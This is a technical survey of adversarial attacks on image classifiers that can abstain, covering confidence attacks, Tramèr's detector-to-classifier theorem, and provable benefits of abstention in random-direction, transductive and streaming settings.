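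| Network | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.067 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.566 |
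| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.617 |

The last column gives the upper limit on the area under the risk-coverage curve, calculated from each network's error rate e. If every error had higher confidence than every correct answer, the selective risk would be 1 up to coverage e and e/c at any higher coverage c, so the area would be e + e ln(1/e). The strongest white-box attack came within 1% of this limit on EfficientNetB0.

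Galil and El-Yaniv's paper is ambiguous about EfficientNet's error rate among its most confident predictions. The introduction gives approximately 20%, which is far too low for an AURC of 0.553. The description of the curve, with almost 100% errors among the most confident 20% of predictions, is consistent with that AURC.

At ε = 0.005, a white-box attacker raised EfficientNetB0's AURC by about four times as much as a black-box attacker did. The black-box attacker used an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks as its substitute model, which probably explains why the ResNet50 target did so much worse than the other targets.

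The results at a budget of 0.0005 apply to an attacker who can alter the numbers that enter the network, but not to one who can only submit a photograph. A change that small is about an eighth of one brightness step, and an ordinary image file stores whole steps, so rounding would erase the perturbation.

An attack with a smaller perturbation budget can cause more errors. When VGG16 answered more than 60% of the images, black-box ACE caused more errors at ε = 0.005 than at ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that one large step can overshoot, and they suggest taking several small steps instead.

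#### Other ways of measuring confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv tried ACE on three other confidence measures. The first was a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. At a white-box budget of ε = 0.0005, the AURC of an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks rose to 0.134, half the 0.269 of a single ResNet50. At ε = 0.005, the ensemble's advantage almost disappeared (0.511 against 0.555). Black-box attacks on an ensemble of five did more damage when the substitute networks shared its architecture. At ε = 0.005, they raised the AURC from 0.064 to 0.279 when the substitutes were also ResNet50s, and to 0.182 when the substitutes had other architectures.

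MC-dropout helped only slightly. A black-box attack on MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.005 raised the AURC to 0.213 with 30 dropout passes, compared with 0.237 with plain softmax confidence. At the same ε, a white-box attack on the MC-dropout classifier raised the AURC to 0.623 when it targeted the softmax confidence of one ordinary pass, but only to 0.588 when it targeted the dropout-based entropy that the classifier actually used.

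SelectiveNet, which learns its acceptance rule during training, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. A version built on ResNet18 had a selective risk of 0.12% at 64.8% coverage. At ε = 0.005, targeting the learned acceptance score raised the risk to 7.47%, and targeting the softmax confidence raised it to 7.96%. The attack that ignored the learned score did at least as well, so keeping such an acceptance rule secret gives an operator little protection.

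#### What ACE can and cannot do

ACE cannot cause more accepted errors than the network makes on clean inputs, which for EfficientNetB0 is 22% of ImageNet images. The wrong-class objective has no such limit, but it usually needs a larger perturbation budget because it has to move correctly classified inputs across a decision boundary.

The AURC also does not measure how many errors would pass a fixed threshold. Suppose an attack gave every wrong answer a confidence of 0.6 and every right answer 0.5. The AURC would be as high as possible, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.80 would abstain on every input, so the operator would lose the service but receive no wrong labels. ACE's AURC figures are most relevant to operators who fix the coverage, so that the classifier always answers a set share of inputs, those on which it is most confident.

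ACE is hard to use on a large scale because it needs true labels. An attacker who only wants accepted errors can raise the confidence of every prediction without knowing the labels, but the selective risk then rises no higher than the network's overall error rate. An attacker who knows the labels can also lower the confidence of correct predictions, so the error rate among the most confident predictions can approach 100%.

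Monitoring accuracy does not reveal the attack, because the attack changes no predicted labels. EfficientNetB0's accuracy was 77.67% at every budget. Galil and El-Yaniv add that services that filter adversarial inputs can more easily catch the larger perturbations that ordinary attacks need.

The error rate among accepted inputs would reveal the attack, but the operator needs true labels for those inputs to calculate it. Those labels are missing if people review only the inputs that the classifier rejects. After ACE, the network has classified most of the rejected inputs correctly, so the reviewers may conclude that the threshold is too strict and lower it.

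### Later attacks on confidence

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, replaced ACE's single step with a repeated search. Their attack tries a small change to the input and keeps it if the network's confidence moves in the desired direction and the predicted label stays the same. One version finds the changes with Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, and another uses PGD. The attack can raise all confidences or lower them all without true labels. With true labels, it can also raise the confidence of wrong answers while lowering that of right ones.

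They report the gap between confidence and accuracy, not selective risk, but their average confidences show that many errors would pass a threshold. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.916. The query-based attack that raised all confidences increased this average to 0.996. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 1, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.96, and at least four in five of them must have been above 0.80. An attacker without true labels can therefore get most existing errors past a fixed threshold, which the AURC does not show.

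The attack also works on traffic signs. On a German benchmark, a ResNet with 97.2% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.980 before the attack. Raising all confidences brought the average to 0.998 with about 12 queries per image, and lowering them all brought it to 0.591 with about 198.

For equal changes in percentage points, raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it:

| Network and data | From 80%: down 10 points | From 80%: up 10 points | From 90%: down 10 points | From 90%: up 10 points |
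|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 9.2 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 98.5 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 8.8 | 55.8 | 20.0 | 883.7 |

The softmax scale explains part of the difference. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% takes a logit change of about 2.4, while lowering it from 90% to 80% takes about 0.8. This factor of three is far below the Vision Transformer's factor of 44, so some networks seem to be hard to push to high confidence for other reasons. Based on these figures, a strict threshold seems to increase the number of queries an attacker needs to produce an accepted error and reduce the number needed to force a rejection. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) deals with an attack that can force rejections by searching for images that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence.

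Obadinma and colleagues also tested three detectors on their perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense was 98% accurate against ordinary Square Attack, but 50.5% accurate, hardly better than guessing, against the query-based attack that raised confidence. The gradient-based version was much easier to detect. SpectralDefense identified it with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and all three detectors were at least 87% accurate on traffic signs. How hard an attack is to detect therefore depends on how the attacker searches, not just on whether the labels change.

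Attackers can also target inputs for which no label is right. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a small Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Without an attack, the network was more uncertain about unfamiliar images than about the kind it was trained on, so an uncertainty threshold removed most of the inputs it could not label. The attack perturbed images to raise or lower the entropy of the network's predictions, and accuracy fell sharply at every threshold. Lowering the entropy for unfamiliar images was harder than raising it for familiar ones, which agrees with the query counts reported by Obadinma and colleagues.

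All of these attackers alter the input. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), the attacker is instead the classifier's operator, who trains it to be uncertain about chosen groups of inputs while still labeling them correctly. The operator can then reject those inputs and cite the model's uncertainty as the reason. The paper proves that network weights with such artificial uncertainty always exist, so checking that the operator ran the model correctly would not expose the abuse.

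## Is rejecting an attacked input easier than classifying it?

Researchers who could not build classifiers that resist attack tried to build detectors, because noticing that someone has tampered with an input seems easier than working out what it showed before. Detectors are selective classifiers that abstain in order to stop attacked inputs. Using robust error with detection as the measure, Tramèr proved in 2022 that detection gives at most a factor-of-two advantage in the perturbation budget if computing time does not matter.

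The paper opens with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. In the first, a classifier without a reject option achieves 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. In the second, a detector achieves 90% against changes of up to 8/255, with the rejection of an attacked image counted as a success. Specialists would doubt the first claim, because the best such classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. Each claim implies the other, although the one about the detector sounds more modest.

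### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector f has robust error with detection $R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f)$ at budget ε. Tramèr's detector-to-classifier theorem gives an ordinary classifier g, with no reject option, for which

$$R_{\varepsilon/2}(g)\ \le\ R^{\mathrm{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f)$$

On clean inputs, g makes no more errors than f does, counting f's rejections as errors. The theorem includes a recipe for g. Given an input x̂, attacked or not, g does the following:

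1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that f accepts, and return the label f gives it.
3. If f rejects everything there, return a random label.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, and the clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 1, with label B. The detector answers A below 0.1, answers B from 0.9 upwards, and rejects everything between. It is robust at ε = 0.8 because an attacker who starts at 0 can only get to 0.8, which is short of the B region.

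An attacker with half that budget moves the input from 0 to 0.4. The detector rejects 0.4, so g searches 0.4 to each side, from 0 to 0.8. The only accepted inputs in that range have the label A, so g returns A. If the attacker could move the input to 0.6, g would search from 0.2 to 1.0 and find only accepted inputs with the label B.

The general proof takes a clean input x with label y and supposes that g gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of x. This can happen in three ways:

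- The detector accepted x̂ and mislabelled it. That is an accepted error within ε/2 of x, and therefore within ε.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an input x′ that the detector mislabels. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore makes an accepted error within ε of x.
- The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. The clean input x is itself within that distance, so the detector rejects x, which robust error with detection counts as a failure.

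In each case the detector f fails on x at budget ε. So f fails at ε on every input where an attacker can fool g at ε/2, and averaging over all inputs gives the inequality.

The recipe resembles minimum distance decoding, a way of correcting errors in transmitted messages. A sender who repeats each bit three times has only two valid words, 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid word, so this code detects up to two errors. To correct the word, the receiver picks the nearer valid one. If the sender sent 000, this corrects 001 but wrongly changes 011 to 111, so the code corrects only one error. In general, a code that detects 2t errors corrects t. In Tramèr's analogy, clean inputs are the valid words and the attacker's perturbation is the noise.

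### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse theorem turns a classifier g with robust error b at ε/2 into a detector whose robust error with detection at ε is at most b. The detector rejects an input if g gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns g's label. On the line, if g switches from A to B at 0.5 and ε is again 0.8, this produces the detector from the earlier example.

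The proof shows that if the detector fails on a clean input x or an attacked version of it, then g is not robust at x. If the detector rejects or mislabels x, then g gives a wrong label somewhere within ε/2 of x. If it instead accepts an attacked version x̂ of x with a wrong label, then g must give that label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so g mislabels an input within ε/2 of x.

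Unlike the detector-to-classifier construction, this one lowers accuracy on clean inputs to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean input close to the decision boundary.

It also leaves those rejected inputs unprotected. On the line, the detector abstains on a clean input at 0.3 with label A, but an attacker with the full budget of 0.8 can move it to 1.1, where the detector accepts it as B. Robust error with detection does not change, as with any abstention that becomes an accepted error. To stop this attack as well, the detector would have to reject everything within 0.8 of the boundary, from −0.3 to 1.3, which includes both clean inputs in the example.

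The detector-to-classifier theorem also extends known limits on robust classifiers to detectors. For some tasks, Tsipras and colleagues had proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that any classifier with low clean error has a high robust error at some distance ε. By the theorem, a detector with low clean error must then have a high robust error with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

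### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors against the best available classifiers at half the distance. Two of the detectors appear twice in the table below. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Images | Distance | ε | Detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
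|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
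| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. For example, a detector with 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best available classifier had only 30% at that distance.

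The detectors' figures are cautious estimates. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr subtracted all of them from 100%, even though one image can cause more than one kind of error. The detector with ε = 4.0 had a clean error of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks and rejected up to 20% of clean images, which leaves at least 56%.

Anyone who believes these results must also believe in a breakthrough in robust classification, which none of the papers claimed. The theorem does not prove the results wrong, but weak testing is a more likely explanation. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The detector with ε = 8.9 on MNIST did face adaptive attacks, but 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

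Earlier attacks support this explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded ten detection methods from seven papers, using attacks designed for each method. One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, also appears in the table (98% on MNIST). It trains the network to put adversarial images in an extra class. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

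The survey has limits. Tramèr chose detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, and interpreted results against fixed attacks as claims about the worst case, though some may not have been meant that way. Three of the twelve detectors beat the best classifier by less than ten percentage points. For CIFAR-10, the comparison uses classifiers from a single paper at every distance. Classifiers trained for the larger distances might have done better, but hardly by enough to close a gap like the one between 75% and 30%.

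### Certified detectors and classifiers

Weak testing cannot inflate a certified result, because a certificate covers every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which learns to assign attacked images to an abstain class. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255. By the reverse theorem, this implies a detector with 39% at 8/255, where Sheikholeslami's detector had 37%. With both distances doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

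Tramèr takes this match as further evidence that current techniques can detect attacks at about twice the distance at which they can classify. The evidence is thin because it consists of two comparisons between the same two methods. Tramèr also concedes that the theorem is less informative here. Given unlimited computing time, one can certify any robust classifier by checking every input in the ball, so it would not have been very surprising if a certified detector had implied a much better but inefficient classifier. Certified detectors have also improved since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with several abstain classes and reports better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

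### Computing time and distance

The recipe for g is far too slow to use because it requires finding an accepted input near x̂, and no efficient exact method for doing this exists when f is a deep network. The survey's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that unlimited computing time would not make robust classification much easier.

Tramèr offers some evidence for this assumption. On one synthetic task, a more robust classifier provably needs more training data, however much computation is available. Adversarial training also reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its weakness is apparently in generalising to new images. And the recipe uses its extra computation only at inference, after the network has been trained. But Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether the assumption is true.

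Rejecting an attacked input is easier than classifying it for some artificial tasks. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes inputs that carry a digital signature, so that a classifier can detect tampering and output a special symbol. An attacker with limited computing power cannot forge the signature, but one with unlimited power can. Robust error with detection counts a forged input as a failure if it exists anywhere in the ball, even if no real attacker could find it. The theorem therefore does not limit detectors whose errors exist but are very hard to find. Photographs carry no signatures, however, and the record of broken detectors gives little reason to think that detectors' errors on photographs are hard to find.

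The distance also has to obey the triangle inequality, and the usual way of measuring adversarial patches does not. A patch attack replaces one connected block of pixels, and the budget limits the size of the block. Suppose the attacker alters a block in the top left corner and the recipe's search alters another in the bottom right. Each change is within the budget, but together they are not a single small patch, so the detector's guarantee does not apply to the result. It is not known whether a similar theorem holds for patches, or for text, where the right measure of distance is also in doubt.

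Tramèr states the reverse theorem for any metric, but the proof relies on a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It may not exist if the distance is the number of changed pixels, because when two images differ in three pixels, no image is within a distance of 1.5 of both.

### The price of a rejection

The proof depends on counting clean rejections as errors. Without that rule, the recipe could start from a detector that rejects everything, and would turn it into a classifier that guesses at random. The theorem therefore allows a detector to stop far more attacks than any classifier could withstand, as long as it rejects many clean inputs. An operator with enough human reviewers may accept those rejections. For two-class problems, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, found a trade-off between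 performance on clean inputs and robustness, regardless of how the region in which the classifier abstains is chosen.

Rejections of attacked inputs, by contrast, are free. Chen and colleagues extended the reverse theorem to every point on their error curve, where rejecting an input counts as a failure if the change is at most αε. For two classes, a detector that rejects everything within δε of the boundary has an error no larger than the classifier's robust error at budget

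$$\varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

The budget is smallest at δ = (1 − α)/2, where both terms equal (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0, the classifier has to be robust only at ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. At α = 0.5 it has to be robust at 0.75ε, and at α = 1 detection gives no advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for some data no selective classifier can do better. An operator therefore gets the full factor of two only by accepting abstentions on almost unaltered inputs.

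### How much a factor of two is worth

Tramèr concludes that a detection option does not help robustness, "or at least, not much". The survey's own figures show that this depends on how quickly a classifier's accuracy falls as the allowed change to the input grows. Accuracy falls slowly for small ℓ∞ changes. The CIFAR-10 classifier kept 85% accuracy at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255, so an ideal detector built from it would raise robust accuracy at 4/255 by six percentage points.

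Accuracy under attack falls steeply as the ℓ2 changes get larger. The classifier in that comparison kept 66% at a distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0, so it would keep between 10% and 30% at 1.7. The reverse theorem implies that a detector could reach 66% at that distance. That is a large gain, but the detector requires the exhaustive search and would also reject or misclassify up to 34% of clean images.

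### Later detectors and the check

Some later work uses the theorems as a guide to building detectors. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) remark that researchers had mostly used the result to cast doubt on defences with a reject option. They combined Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction with transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs, possibly attacked, before it answers. They also replaced the construction's exhaustive search with a gradient search. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their method had a robust accuracy of 73.9%.

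Palumbo and colleagues point out that this passes Tramèr's check, because it is below the 79% that the best classifier achieves at 4/255. The check is lenient here because the 79% comes from one of the strongest classifiers of its time, whereas their own ResNet-20 network kept only 44.8% at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial training. The theorem also concerns a fixed detector, not one that retrains on the inputs it has to judge.

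The results for rejection without transduction are harder to interpret. In the main comparison, an adversarially trained network scores 63.4% with a reject option and 44.8% without one. But a separate comparison of attacks gives 45.8% for what the paper describes as the same kind of model under the same attack objective. If the lower figure is right, the reject option added only one percentage point. In that second comparison, accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack, which does not account for the acceptance rule, so an evaluation with AutoAttack alone would have suggested a substantial gain.

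Other claims cannot yet be checked properly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08% under an adaptive attack, and that of a much weaker one from 6.84% to 77.44%. The second result is suspicious because it implies that a fairly robust classifier can be built around a network that an attacker can almost always fool. However, the score appears to count only attacked inputs, so applying the theorem would first require subtracting the clean inputs that the system rejects or mislabels.

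The check is also used outside work on adversarial images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a study of model theft, uses Tramèr's result in its argument about how hard it is to recognise queries that do not resemble a model's training data.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider that Tramèr's construction requires too much computation to deploy, and propose a faster one. If a network's outputs cannot change quickly as the input changes, a small perturbation that switches the label must leave the input close to the decision boundary. Their detector therefore rejects inputs whose top class is only narrowly ahead. To stop every successful attack within the perturbation budget, including attacks on clean inputs that were already near the boundary, it has to reject a wider band of inputs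 than Tramèr's construction does.

The detectors reject many clean images along with the attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they rejected every successful attack in the tests, with a formal guarantee for 62% to 82% of them. But at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the network cut this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

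Both results easily pass Tramèr's check. With 32.2% of clean images rejected, robust accuracy with detection can be at most 67.8%, so the implied classifier has at most 67.8% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.25. The best classifier in Tramèr's survey already had 66% at the larger distance of 0.85. The ordinary network accepted only 6.4% of clean images, so its near-perfect detection of attacks implies almost nothing about classification.

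## Settings in which abstaining provably helps

Tramèr's theorems concern an attacker who can make any change to an input within a fixed distance. Against some other kinds of attacker, a classifier with the option to abstain can succeed where every classifier without it fails.

### Unlimited changes in a random direction

A small change to an image's pixels can cause a large change inside a network. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, model this in feature space, where the coordinates of each input are the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The attacker knows the network, the training data and the true label. It can move the input's point any distance, but only along a line in a random direction or, in the general version, within a random subspace of several dimensions. They assume the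 change in pixels is small, so the true label stays the same.

If a classifier cannot abstain, this attacker succeeds on almost every example of at least one class with a probability of nearly one half or more. The argument uses a ball so large that almost all clean examples lie close to its centre. The classifier has to label every point in the ball, so at least one class gets no more than half of the volume. From almost any example of that class, a random move within the ball ends at a point with a different label about half the time or more. Changing the decision boundary to protect this class makes another class vulnerable.

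Balcan and colleagues propose a classifier that finds the training example nearest to the input in feature space. It returns that example's label if the distance is below a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. It therefore answers only inside small balls around the training examples, and the attacker's line has to pass through a ball of the wrong class to make it return a wrong label.

Suppose the nearest training example of another class is 10 units away and τ is 1. In two dimensions, about 6.4% of the lines through the input hit the ball of radius τ around that example. In three dimensions, about 0.5% do, and each further dimension divides the share by more than ten. With m training examples, n dimensions and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the attacker's chance of success is at most about $m(c\tau/r)^{n-1}$, where c is a constant.

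The classifier has to decide whether to abstain based on a point's distance from the training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that a linear classifier that abstains near its decision boundary can still be fooled, because an attacker who can move a point far enough can push it past the region where the classifier abstains.

However, the classifier also rejects every clean input further than τ from all training examples. Few clean inputs are that far away if they form tight clusters and there are enough training examples to cover those clusters. A smaller τ makes errors on accepted inputs rarer but requires more training data to cover the same clusters.

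Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 512-dimensional features and an attacker limited to a random line. They computed the best attack exactly. These are the results for features that a network learned from labelled images:

| Classifier | Error on clean images | Error under attack | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no abstention | 5.6% | 100% | none |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 3 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
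| Nearest neighbour, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, outliers removed | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, outliers removed | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Removing outliers means deleting every training example that lies within τ of an example of another class. The result in the last row is very good, and the classifier rejects just 3.3% of clean images. But with features learned without labels, the same settings gave a similar error under attack (3.1%) and rejected 49.9% of clean images.

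The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to choose the direction. An attacker who could choose would move the point straight to a training example of another class. Balcan and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by allowing some directions to be up to κ times as likely as under a uniform choice, which multiplies the error bound by about κ. A real attacker may have much more control. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker with access to the gradients can probably move 512 features in most directions.

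### Any test input at all

In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the attacker may replace any number of test inputs with anything it likes, and it knows the training data, the trained classifier and the learner's code. One of the paper's examples is spammers who disguise explicit images with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle, that a small perturbation budget would not cover.

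The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the correct labels must follow a fixed rule from a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals. Second, the learner must see the whole test set, without labels, before it decides what to reject.

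The second condition is necessary because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier accepts and misclassifies can submit it thousands of times. A classifier that handles each input separately will accept every copy, but the copies form a suspicious cluster in the full test set.

For example, a learner can use this when inputs are positive inside an unknown interval and negative outside it. Suppose all the training examples are negative. The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, or beyond the outermost ones. The learner abstains on the test inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them, and labels the rest negative. It then makes at most k errors, wherever the attacker places its inputs.

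The algorithm Rejectron extends this idea to other classes:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

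Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When Rejectron stops, the inputs that it accepts but h mislabels make up at most a fraction ε of the test set, because otherwise the correct rule would have met the conditions in step 2. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension d, the share of test inputs the classifier mislabels and the share of clean inputs it rejects are both at most about $\sqrt{(2d/n)\log_2 2n}$, with high probability. For intervals, this bound is 7.6% when n is 10,000 and 0.9% when n is a million. Ordinary learning, without an attacker, achieves a much better rate of about d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no learner in their setting can achieve a rate better than order √(d/n).

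The bound on rejections covers only inputs that the attacker left alone, so an attacker can still cause the rejection of everything it replaces. When labels are noisy and the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, changing one pixel per copy by at most 4 brightness steps. These copies made up half of the test set. A model trained to tell training images from test images was enough to keep the error low while rejecting few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet's reported error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% under this attack. The second figure is too high for a test set that was half ordinary letters,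 so it may cover only the copies. The attack was easy to notice in the test set as a whole, so a more varied attack would be a harder test.

### Injected inputs in a stream

Many classifiers have to respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T rounds. In each round, the input is either drawn from a fixed distribution or chosen by the attacker. The learner returns a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label, but it is never told whether the input came from the attacker. The attacker can inject any number of inputs but cannot falsify labels, which always follow one rule from a known class.

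The theory counts misclassifications in all rounds, and wrongful abstentions, which are abstentions on natural inputs. Abstaining on an injected input is free.

Thresholds are the simplest case. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes from "no" to "yes" at an unknown point. There is always a gap between the highest input known to be "no" and the lowest known to be "yes". An attacker who injects inputs into this gap can make a learner that cannot abstain err in a fixed share of all rounds.

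A learner that abstains in the gap makes no errors. The attacker's inputs can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct. Among n natural inputs, only the two on either side of the threshold could fall into the gap left by the others, so the latest input falls there with probability at most 2/n. Over T rounds, this adds up to about 2 log T wrongful abstentions, or about 18 in 10,000 rounds.

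If the learner abstains whenever it has any doubt, the number of wrongful abstentions on intervals can grow in proportion to T, so it has to risk some errors and learn from them. For a known distribution, Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as the probability that k random natural inputs could still have every combination of labels, where k starts at d and falls as the learner rules out candidates. For each new input, the learner calculates how much of this uncertainty would remain under each of the two labels. It abstains if at least 60% would remain under both, and otherwise returns the label that would leave more.

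Each error therefore removes at least 40% of the uncertainty, which limits the number of errors. The learner seldom abstains on natural inputs, because for most of them at least one label would remove a lot of uncertainty. It makes about d² log T misclassifications and at most 6d wrongful abstentions. For intervals (d = 2) and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 37 misclassifications and at most 12 wrongful abstentions.

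#### When the distribution is unknown

Knowing the distribution exactly is a strong assumption, and the learner can't estimate it from past inputs because the attacker may have injected any of them. For classes with VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that works without knowing the distribution. On average, it makes at most 2√(T log T) misclassifications and √(T log T) wrongful abstentions, or 607 and 303 over 10,000 rounds.

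Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some of these classes no algorithm can do much better without knowing the distribution. Misclassifications and wrongful abstentions together must number at least on the order of √T, written Ω(√T). As T grows from 10,000 rounds to a million, √T grows from 100 to 1,000, while log T grows only from about 9 to 14. The failure rate still falls towards zero, but slowly, from about one round in a hundred to one in a thousand, up to a constant factor.

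The proof uses a tree in which the label is "yes" for points on one secret path from the root and "no" for all others. For 10,000 rounds, it divides the stream into about 100 blocks of 100 rounds. The inputs in each block are random children of the next point on the path, and about one child in a hundred is on the path. One randomly chosen block is natural, and the attacker injects the others.

The learner cannot identify which block is natural, so each abstention has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongful. Answering "no" has about the same chance of being wrong until the "yes" child has appeared, and in about 37% of blocks it never does. Whatever the learner does, each round therefore adds an expected error on the order of 1/100. A learner given the distribution could identify the natural block and abstain without penalty in all the others. The bound does not apply to every class with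 VC dimension 1, since thresholds still need only about 18 abstentions.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that for any α between 0 and 1, some attacker forces the learner to make at least $T^\alpha/32$ misclassifications or at least $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ wrongful abstentions on average over $T$ rounds. For α = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, this means about 3 misclassifications or 50 wrongful abstentions. For α = 1/4, it means about 0.3 misclassifications or 500 wrongful abstentions, so a learner that averages fewer than 0.3 misclassifications against this attacker must wrongly abstain in at least 5% of rounds on average.

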